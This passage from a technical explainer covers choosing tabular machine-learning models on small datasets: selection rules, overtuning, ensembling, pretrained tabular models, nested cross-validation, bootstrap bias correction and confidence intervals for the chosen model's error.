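Another approach leaves the scoring alone and changes which candidate wins. The one-standard-error rule, which dates from work on pruning decision trees in the 1980s, takes the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. Suppose a search on 300 rows compares linear models with different numbers of features:

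| Features | Mistakes on 300 rows | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 22.3% |
| 6 | 58 | 19.3% |
| 12 | 55 | 18.3% |
| 25 | 54 | 18.0% |
| 40 | 56 | 18.7% |

The 25-feature model has the lowest error, 18%, with 8, 13, 10, 14 and 9 mistakes on its five folds of 60 rows. The standard deviation of the five error rates is 4.3 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 1.9 points. Models within one standard error of the lowest error have an error of at most 19.9%, and the simplest of these has six features.

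This caution can make the choice less reliable. In the earlier example, two models differ on 20% of rows and their true accuracies are one point apart, and picking the higher score on 300 rows gives the worse model 35% of the time. The rule would keep the simpler model unless the other led by more than about 2.3 points, the standard error of one score at 80% accuracy. It would pick the wrong model 10% of the time if the simpler model is truly better, and 69% of the time if the complex model is. When both cases are equally likely, that averages 40%, which is slightly worse than taking the top score.

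The one-standard-error rule is too strict because it uses the noise in one score, and the difference between two models' scores on the same rows is often less noisy. The rule makes sense if the user values a simple model for its own sake or has reason to think the search inflated the complex model's score. It also requires ranking the models by simplicity. Model B, at 19.5%, is within one standard error of model A, but if one is a forest and the other a neural network, neither is clearly simpler.

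Ng (1997) proposed passing over the top score for a different reason. Suppose three of 60 validation patients have wrongly recorded outcomes. The best possible model is marked wrong on those three. A long enough search will find a candidate that matches the wrong records, often by making bad predictions for similar patients. The top-scoring models are then worse than those scoring just below them.

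His method estimates the true error of the best-scoring of n candidates for different values of n, which shows how many candidates a search can try before it starts fitting the validation rows. It then picks the candidate at the matching percentile. If the ideal number is 50 and the search tried 500, it picks roughly the tenth best instead of the best. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, the method beat picking the top-scoring candidate on noisy artificial data but was too conservative when there was little noise. It works only for random search and only for metrics that average over rows, which excludes AUC.

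A third option, available with Bayesian optimisation, is to pick the candidate with the best score predicted by the surrogate model. Suppose one candidate has an error of 17% but candidates with similar settings have errors around 20%, while another candidate and its neighbours all have errors around 18%. The surrogate will usually predict a lower error for the second candidate, because the first one's score looks like luck. Schneider and colleagues cite Lévesque (2018), who tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that this choice could improve generalisation further when combined with reshuffling. Reshuffling plausibly helps because a fixed split scores neighbouring candidates on the same validation rows, so smoothing over their scores does not remove the luck they share.

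### The optimiser and the length of the search

Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 candidates with AUC as the metric. The table shows the effects of switching to each optimiser and of stopping HEBO early.

| Change | Odds of overtuning | Size of relative overtuning | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEBO instead of random search | × 1.09 | × 0.74 | −0.21 points |
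| SMAC3 instead of random search | × 1.21 | × 0.77 | −0.03 points (not significant) |
| HEBO with early stopping instead of without | Small effect | × 0.76 | |

Bayesian optimisation overtunes slightly more often than random search, but less severely. Regret doesn't measure which search found the better model, but Nagler and colleagues also compared test scores. On those, HEBO and SMAC3 generally beat random search, though by less when every candidate had its own split. The choice of optimiser seems to matter less than how the search scores its candidates.

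The early-stopping rule from Makarova and colleagues (2022) compares the surrogate's estimate of how much improvement is still possible with the noise in the cross-validation score. The search stops once the noise is larger, because further progress would be hard to tell from luck. This saves computing time, and it reduced the size of overtuning by about a quarter in runs with 5-fold cross-validation. That reduction alone doesn't prove that the final models were better, since any shorter search has fewer chances to overtune. The rule can also stop the search before it finds a better candidate, and it relies on an estimate of the cross-validation variance, which has no unbiased estimator.

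### Averaging instead of picking

A user who can't decide between A and B could keep both and average their predicted probabilities. Suppose a patient did return to hospital, and A gave this a probability of 0.9 and B gave it 0.4. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, with an average of 0.185. The average prediction is 0.65, with a squared error of only 0.1225. In general,

error of the average prediction = average error of the models − spread of their predictions around the average.

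The spread is never negative, so under squared loss, averaging is at least as good as picking one of the models at random. Averaging may still be worse than the better model, but the user doesn't know which one that is.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of averaging on 51 datasets with at least 500 training rows. For each main algorithm, it scored a default configuration and 200 random ones by 8-fold cross-validation, then either kept the best or built a weighted ensemble of several. CatBoost ranked first with a single tuned configuration, but two neural networks and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, overtook it with ensembles. When a holdout replaced 8-fold cross-validation, every algorithm did much worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of those that already average many models internally. This comparison combines the benefit of a more reliable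 score with that of averaging, since the cross-validated versions average their eight fold models.

TabArena keeps adding new models and rates them on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost. The ratings below come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and cover TabArena's 36 smallest datasets, which have 500 to 10,000 training rows. RealMLP is a neural network, and TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 are pretrained models that run with default settings.

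| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Training seconds per 1,000 rows, default / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1157 | 1294 | 1311 | 3 / 884 |
| LightGBM | 1158 | 1338 | 1372 | 4 / 892 |
| CatBoost | 1305 | 1337 | 1349 | 8 / 1,739 |
| RealMLP | 1212 | 1382 | 1455 | 16 / 3,772 |
| TabICLv2 | 1553 | | | 0.8 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1796 | | | 2 |

Ensembling helped all four conventional models after tuning. RealMLP gained 73 points, enough to win about 60% of comparisons against its single tuned version, while CatBoost gained only 12. Ensembles predict more slowly, though, because several models have to run on every new row.

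The ensemble weights can themselves overfit, because greedy selection from 50 candidates makes 1,250 comparisons in 25 steps, all on the same validation labels. Erickson and colleagues found that the best models on the leaderboard did not always get the largest weights in their combined ensemble. They suspect that greedy selection favours models whose validation scores are better than their test scores. *TabPack* (2026) trains neural networks with many different hyperparameters and combines them greedily. On TabArena's classification tasks, where the validation sets are small, it did better when it scored the ensemble by training loss instead of validation score. Training loss is normally a poor guide for choosing models, so the validation scores must have been a poor guide too.

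Despite this, the four ensembles in the table beat their single tuned versions, so on average combining models helps more than overfitting the weights hurts. Giving the few best candidates equal weights would leave less to overfit, but could give a weak model too much influence.

### Fewer candidates, better defaults and pretrained models

A search that tries fewer candidates is less likely to be misled by a lucky score. If all the candidates are 80% accurate, have independent errors and are scored on 300 rows, the winner's score is about 5.8 percentage points too high with 100 candidates and 3.1 with seven, the number in AutoGluon's newest top preset. But a small set works only if it includes a candidate that suits the user's data.

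Tuning can add little to a model with good defaults. Tuning CatBoost takes about 200 times as long as fitting it once and raises its rating by only 32 points, while LightGBM needs tuning and gains 180 points from it. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026) reports an example from waterjet cutting with about 16 rows in each validation fold. Sixty trials of Bayesian optimisation with 5-fold cross-validation lowered the error of gradient boosting and a support vector machine by 0.08 to 0.09 mm, but raised the error of a two-stage model that combined a physics formula with a Gaussian process from 0.432 to 0.504 mm. A plain Gaussian process without this search had an error of 0.411 mm, lower than both of the models that tuning had improved.

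Pretrained tabular models take this furthest. They need no tuning, so there are no candidates to compare and no winner's luck, and every labelled row can be used for training. Going by the ratings above, TabPFN-3.5 with default settings should beat a tuned and ensembled RealMLP in about 88% of comparisons on small datasets. Prior Labs sells TabPFN and employs several of TabArena's maintainers, but other developers' models show the same pattern. On the newer leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers all 51 datasets, Kumo-Tabular leads 99 methods with a rating of 1,957 at default settings, compared with 1,411 for LightGBM after tuning and ensembling.

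The advantage is less clear outside such benchmarks. In BeyondArena, pretrained models led on tables with as few as 100 training rows, but tuned conventional models did better when the test rows came from new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has caught up with conventional models on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. However, the uncertainty is large, and Prior Labs gave its model the group identifier, which the benchmark normally removes on some of these tasks.

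*TabBioMed*, which selected its models before TabPFN-3.5 came out, found no significant pairwise differences among the ten best models on its 94 biomedical datasets. The ten were five pretrained models, two neural networks and three tree-based methods. The median time to predict 1,000 rows was 24 seconds for the top-ranked pretrained model and 0.02 seconds for LightGBM.

Users can also bring the selection problem back. If they try ten pretrained models on 300 rows and keep the one with the best cross-validation score, they are running a search again, with ten candidates instead of 500.

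## How can performance be estimated when there is too little data for a test set?

The score used to pick the winning model is a poor basis for reporting its error, whether the search tries ten candidates or 500, but a small table has few rows to spare for a test set. Suppose a user has 100 rows and sets 20 aside. A model with a true accuracy of 80% gets between 13 and 19 of those 20 rows right about 96% of the time, which is a test accuracy of 65% to 95%.

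Holding out 20 of 100 rows also leaves the search with less data. Boosted trees with the learning curve from the earlier example, 13 + 1,400/n percent, have an error of 27% with 100 training rows and 30.5% with 80. Refitting on all 100 rows afterwards recovers those 3.5 points, but the search still selects a model using only 80 rows.

Two methods use every row for both model selection and performance estimation. Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search on subsets of the data, while bootstrap bias correction repeats only the final choice of model.

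### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation treats the search as if it were a single learning algorithm and cross-validates that. With 100 rows, 100 candidates, five outer folds and five inner folds, it works like this:

1. Deal the rows into five outer folds of 20.
2. Put outer fold 1 aside. Split the other 80 rows into five inner folds of 16, score all 100 candidates by cross-validation on them, and pick the best. This takes 500 fits.
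3. Refit that winner on all 80 rows, which takes one more fit, and predict the 20 rows in outer fold 1.
4. Forget everything and start again with outer fold 2 aside, then fold 3, and so on.
5. Count the mistakes in the 100 outer predictions. Their share is the nested score.
6. Run the search once more on all 100 rows to get the model to keep.

The estimate takes 5 × 501 = 2,505 fits and the final model another 501, or 3,006 in total. That is six times as many as the search alone, so a one-hour AutoML run becomes a six-hour one. Tsamardinos and colleagues use one fewer inner fold than outer folds, which takes K² × C + K + 1 fits for K outer folds and C candidates, or 2,506 here.

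Nested cross-validation scores each selected model on an outer fold whose rows had no influence on the search, so picking the best of 100 candidates can't inflate the score. As with ordinary cross-validation, this holds only if no information leaks between folds, but here the condition applies to both the inner and outer folds.

Like any cross-validation score, the nested score estimates the performance of a procedure, here the whole search run on 80 rows, rather than that of the final model. Nesting also doesn't remove the noise in the score. The user who kept back 100 of 400 rows could have searched on all 400 and used nested cross-validation, which would have given a standard error closer to 2 points than 4.

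### When the inner searches disagree

The five inner searches may well select different models, perhaps a random forest twice and a linear model with three different penalties. Any two searches share only 60 of their 80 rows, and luck can decide between candidates of nearly equal quality. If the winners differ but do about equally well on their outer folds, the choice hardly matters. If one kind of winner does much worse, the search sometimes selects a poor model, and the nested score correctly includes the resulting drop in performance.

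The final settings come from an ordinary cross-validated search on all the data, as Wainer and Cawley (2018) explain in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. Nesting therefore doesn't change which model the user ends up with. Keeping the inner winner with the best outer score instead would turn the outer folds into validation data and make that score optimistic, and each outer score is based on only 20 rows.

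### How researchers came to nest

According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to separate cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing it. Nested cross-validation became popular much later, around 2005, in bioinformatics, where a study may have thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen patients.

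Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied the bias that can arise when the same cross-validation is used to tune a classifier and estimate its error. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 simulated gene measurements unrelated to the class. They tuned one classifier by 10-fold cross-validation and another by leave-one-out, then measured each classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples.

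| Classifier | Cross-validation error after tuning | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile. It has only one setting to tune, yet its cross-validation error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. A researcher with one of those datasets would have had a publishable predictor with no real predictive power. The support vector machine selected its three features separately in each fold, so the gap between its cross-validation error and its test error came from tuning, not from leaked feature selection.

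With nesting, the average estimate for shrunken centroids was 54.2% on data without signal, where every classifier has a true error of 50%. The excess probably comes from the leave-one-out outer loop, which biases predictions towards the wrong class when the two classes are equally large, as in the earlier stacking example. Varma and Simon attribute it to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the number of training samples can't change the true error on such data. On data with signal, nesting gave the support vector machine an estimate of 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%.

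### Two biased shortcuts

Cawley and Talbot compared two shortcuts with a protocol that repeats the tuning for every training set, using the 13 benchmark datasets on which they had compared simple and flexible kernels. Both shortcuts seem less harmful than reporting the best score of a search on random data, which few people would now do.

One shortcut is to tune on only the first five of a dataset's 100 train/test splits and use the median of the five chosen settings for all 100. Many papers had done this because tuning 100 times was too slow on the computers of 2001. The shortcut lowered the apparent error of kernel ridge regression on 11 of the 13 datasets, by a full point on the heart data. When tuning was repeated for every split, kernel ridge regression and two other classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. When Cawley and Talbot used the median settings for kernel ridge regression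 alone, it performed significantly better than both.

Part of the bias arises because rows used for tuning in one split appear in the test sets of others. But the bias remained on artificial data in which no test row had been used for tuning. The median of five searches is steadier than the result of one, so the classifier got better settings than a user with a single table could have found. The shortcut also inflated the scores of the least reliable tuning methods most, because the median removed the most noise from their settings.

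The other shortcut is to tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with the settings fixed. An AutoML user does this by copying the winning model's settings from the log and cross-validating them as if they had been chosen in advance. In Cawley and Talbot's experiment, this error estimate was too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.28 percentage points on average. The gap was 1.19 points on the breast cancer data (26.3% instead of 27.5%) and 0.54 on the thyroid data (3.7% instead of 4.3%).

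These gaps are much smaller than Varma and Simon's 12 points. The datasets had more rows and a real signal, and there were only two settings to tune. Even so, the gaps were often as large as the differences between competing classifiers, which casts doubt on any paper that claims a half-point improvement.

### Nesting just to choose a classifier

Suppose a user tunes a random forest, a support vector machine and a boosted-tree model separately and wants to keep the best of the three. Flat cross-validation, as Wainer and Cawley call it, compares the scores that the tuning already produced. Comparing nested cross-validation scores instead takes more computation.

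They tried flat and nested cross-validation on 115 two-class datasets. For each dataset, they drew six random halves, chose an algorithm on each half with each method (the nested version used five folds inside five), and measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half.

| Algorithms to choose from | Same choice | Same choice by chance | Same choice, 32 datasets with 2,000 or more rows |
|---|---|---|---|
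| The best 3 | 71% | 33% | 80% |
| All 12 | 62% | 8% | 71% |

When the choices differed, their accuracies were usually close. Wainer and Cawley compared this gap with the difference between a nested estimate and the accuracy on the other half of the data, an error the user has to accept anyway. The gap was smaller than that error by 0.4 points on average. This test is fairly lenient, because it shows that the gap is small relative to the estimation error, not that it is zero. Always using a random forest, with no selection, still failed it by 1.1 points.

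The two papers, both co-authored by Cawley, have compatible results. Flat scores are too optimistic to report as performance estimates, but they still rank the algorithms correctly if the search inflates them all by about the same amount. This was roughly true in the 2018 study because no algorithm had more than three settings to tune. Even so, boosted trees, which had one more setting than the forest or the support vector machine, ranked third by nested scores and first by flat ones. In the older experiment, where the flexible kernel had up to 61 settings and the simple one had two, the flat scores were mostly better for the wrong kernel.

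Wainer and Cawley limit their advice to practitioners who want one good classifier. A scientist who wants to show that one algorithm beats another still needs nested cross-validation. So does someone choosing between two AutoML systems, because the system that tunes more extensively will tend to have the more inflated score.

### Repeating only the choice

Nesting is expensive because it refits every candidate in every outer fold. But an ordinary search has already made an out-of-fold prediction for every row with every candidate, and choosing the winner from that table takes almost no time. Tsamardinos and colleagues repeat just this step:

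1. Run the search as usual and keep the table of out-of-fold predictions, with one line per row and one column per candidate.
2. Draw as many rows from the table as it has, with replacement. Some rows come up twice or more, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Pick the candidate with the lowest error on the drawn rows.
4. Score that candidate on the rows that the draw missed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores.

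Only the reported error changes. The model is still the one that performed best on the full table, refitted on all the data.

Here is a table of six rows and three candidates, where a cross marks a wrong prediction:

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | ✗ | |
| 2 | | ✗ | |
| 3 | | | ✗ |
| 4 | | | ✗ |
| 5 | | | ✗ |
| 6 | ✗ | | |

A wins with one mistake in six, an error of 17%. Three draws might go as follows:

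| Rows drawn | Mistakes by A, B, C | Pick | Rows missed | Error of the pick on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 3, 3 | A | 5, 6 | 1 of 2 |
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6 | 2, 1, 3 | B | 2, 5 | 1 of 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | A | 4 | 0 of 1 |

These average 33%. The average over every possible draw is 34%, with ties going to the candidate that did better on the full table. The mean error of the three candidates is 33%, so the correction removes A's apparent advantage on six rows, which seems about right.

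### Bias and cost against nesting

In simulations with 20 to 1,000 rows, nested cross-validation was almost unbiased, while the bootstrap correction tended to understate accuracy. The bootstrap estimates averaged 1.3 points below those from nested cross-validation, and the largest gap was 3.4 points, with 20 rows. On samples from nine real datasets, both methods had low bias, though nested cross-validation overestimated AUC by about 0.03 on two of the datasets at 40 rows.

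The correction takes far less computing than nesting. With ten folds and the 610 candidates in that experiment, the search and its final refit take 6,101 fits. The correction adds none, whereas nesting brings the total to 61,011 and uses the extra fits only to estimate the error. Tsamardinos and colleagues also used the same computing time as nesting to repeat the cross-validation ten times and correct the winner's score. With 40 rows or more, this picked better models than nesting did on seven of the nine datasets. On the other two, which method picked the better model depended on the number of rows.

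Such corrections can easily go wrong. An earlier method by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, which takes little computation, estimates the optimism by comparing the winner's error on each fold with the lowest error of any candidate on that fold. If the folds are tiny, some candidate is nearly always perfect on each one, and the method then doubles the winner's estimated error, for example from 70% to 140%.

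The bootstrap correction assumes a list of candidates fixed in advance, as in random search or a portfolio. If Bayesian optimisation used early scores to decide what to try next, resampling the finished table can't reproduce those decisions. Paraschakis and colleagues say it is unclear how much bias this leaves. The correction also uses the out-of-fold predictions as they are, so it misses any inflation from early stopping on the scoring fold. Ensemble weights are easier to handle, because the user can recompute them from the drawn rows in step 3. Nested cross-validation handles all of these cases if each outer run repeats the complete procedure.

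### Confidence intervals for the winner

A single performance estimate from 100 rows doesn't show how uncertain it is. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method meant to capture the true value in 95% of repeated analyses, and the share in which it actually does so is its coverage. The middle 95% of the 1,000 scores already computed in step 4 of the bootstrap correction can serve as such an interval.

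Paraschakis and colleagues compared nine ways of computing such intervals for the winner of an AutoML search. Three of the four researchers work for the company that sells JADBio, the AutoML product that ran the searches, and Honda, which employs the fourth, paid for part of the study. The bootstrap correction and a faster variant, both from the JADBio group, performed best. The comparison did not include nested cross-validation. The code and predictions are public, so others can check the result.

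They drew 100 small samples from each of 11 real datasets, searched 766 candidates using ten-fold cross-validation, and measured the winning candidate's true AUC on the remaining rows. The intervals were one-sided, giving only a lower limit for the AUC. The naive method in the table below resamples the winner's predictions as if there had been no search.

| Training rows | Coverage, bootstrap correction | Coverage, naive method | Average gap between true AUC and lower limit, bootstrap correction |
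|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5 datasets) | 93–97% | 28–44% | 0.01–0.24 |
| 500 (6 datasets) | 92–100% | 59–90% | 0.02–0.06 |

With 50 rows, the naive limit was wrong more often than right. The corrected limit was reliable, but on three of the five datasets it lay about 0.2 below the true AUC. For a model with an AUC of 0.75, that means a lower limit of about 0.55, hardly better than guessing. The study covers only AUC and two-class problems. In the 2017 experiments, repeating the cross-validation narrowed the intervals for samples under 100 rows, and three or four repeats gave most of the benefit.

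### Intervals for a recipe chosen in advance

Bates and colleagues also use the name nested cross-validation, but for a different purpose. Their fitting procedure is fixed and involves no tuning, and they use the extra layer to estimate how far a cross-validation score typically is from the true error.

1. Put one of ten folds aside and cross-validate on the other nine.
2. Fit the recipe to those nine folds and score it on the fold set aside.
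3. Square the difference between the two scores.
4. Subtract the part of that square due to noise in the small outer fold, which is the variance of its losses divided by its number of rows.
5. Average over all ten folds and many reshuffles. After a small adjustment for sample size, the square root is the standard error.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that one run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased variance estimate. This method avoids that limit by fitting the model many more times. The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the fitted model's true error in simulations. The ideal rate is 10%. The ordinary interval treats all the out-of-fold losses as independent.

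| Simulated data | Rows | Ordinary interval missed | Nested interval missed | Nested width ÷ ordinary width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 20 features | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Two classes, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Two classes, 1,000 features | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.7 |
| Numerical outcome, 500 features | 50 | 22% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Numerical outcome, 500 features | 100 | 27% | 5% | 1.9 |

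All of these used linear models, but *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* covers 13 interval methods, seven learning algorithms and 19 data sources. Only three of the 13 methods come with a proof that they work on large samples, and one of those proofs concerns the average error of the fold models instead of the final model's error. The methods also differ widely in how many model fits they need. For 100 rows, the corrected t-interval needs one fit per split, perhaps 20 in total, while a method that swaps rows one at a time needs 520 with ten folds, and Bates's method needs 100 for every reshuffle.

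*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which the model is already finished and only the test cases vary. It covers 19 models on 12 tasks each for classification and segmentation. For each model and task, the researchers fit a smooth distribution to the real scores, draw 10,000 synthetic samples at each of several sizes, and count how often each type of interval contains the true value. Testing intervals this way for a model chosen by a search would also require repeating the search.

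In principle, Bates's interval can be applied to a whole search by treating the search as the recipe. Each of the 100 fits per reshuffle then becomes a search of 501 fits, for a total of 50,100 fits per reshuffle. At a tenth of a second per fit, one reshuffle takes about 84 minutes, and the simulations averaged over 200 random splits. The bootstrap interval needs no extra fits, so it is the practical choice for most small tables when the candidates were fixed in advance.
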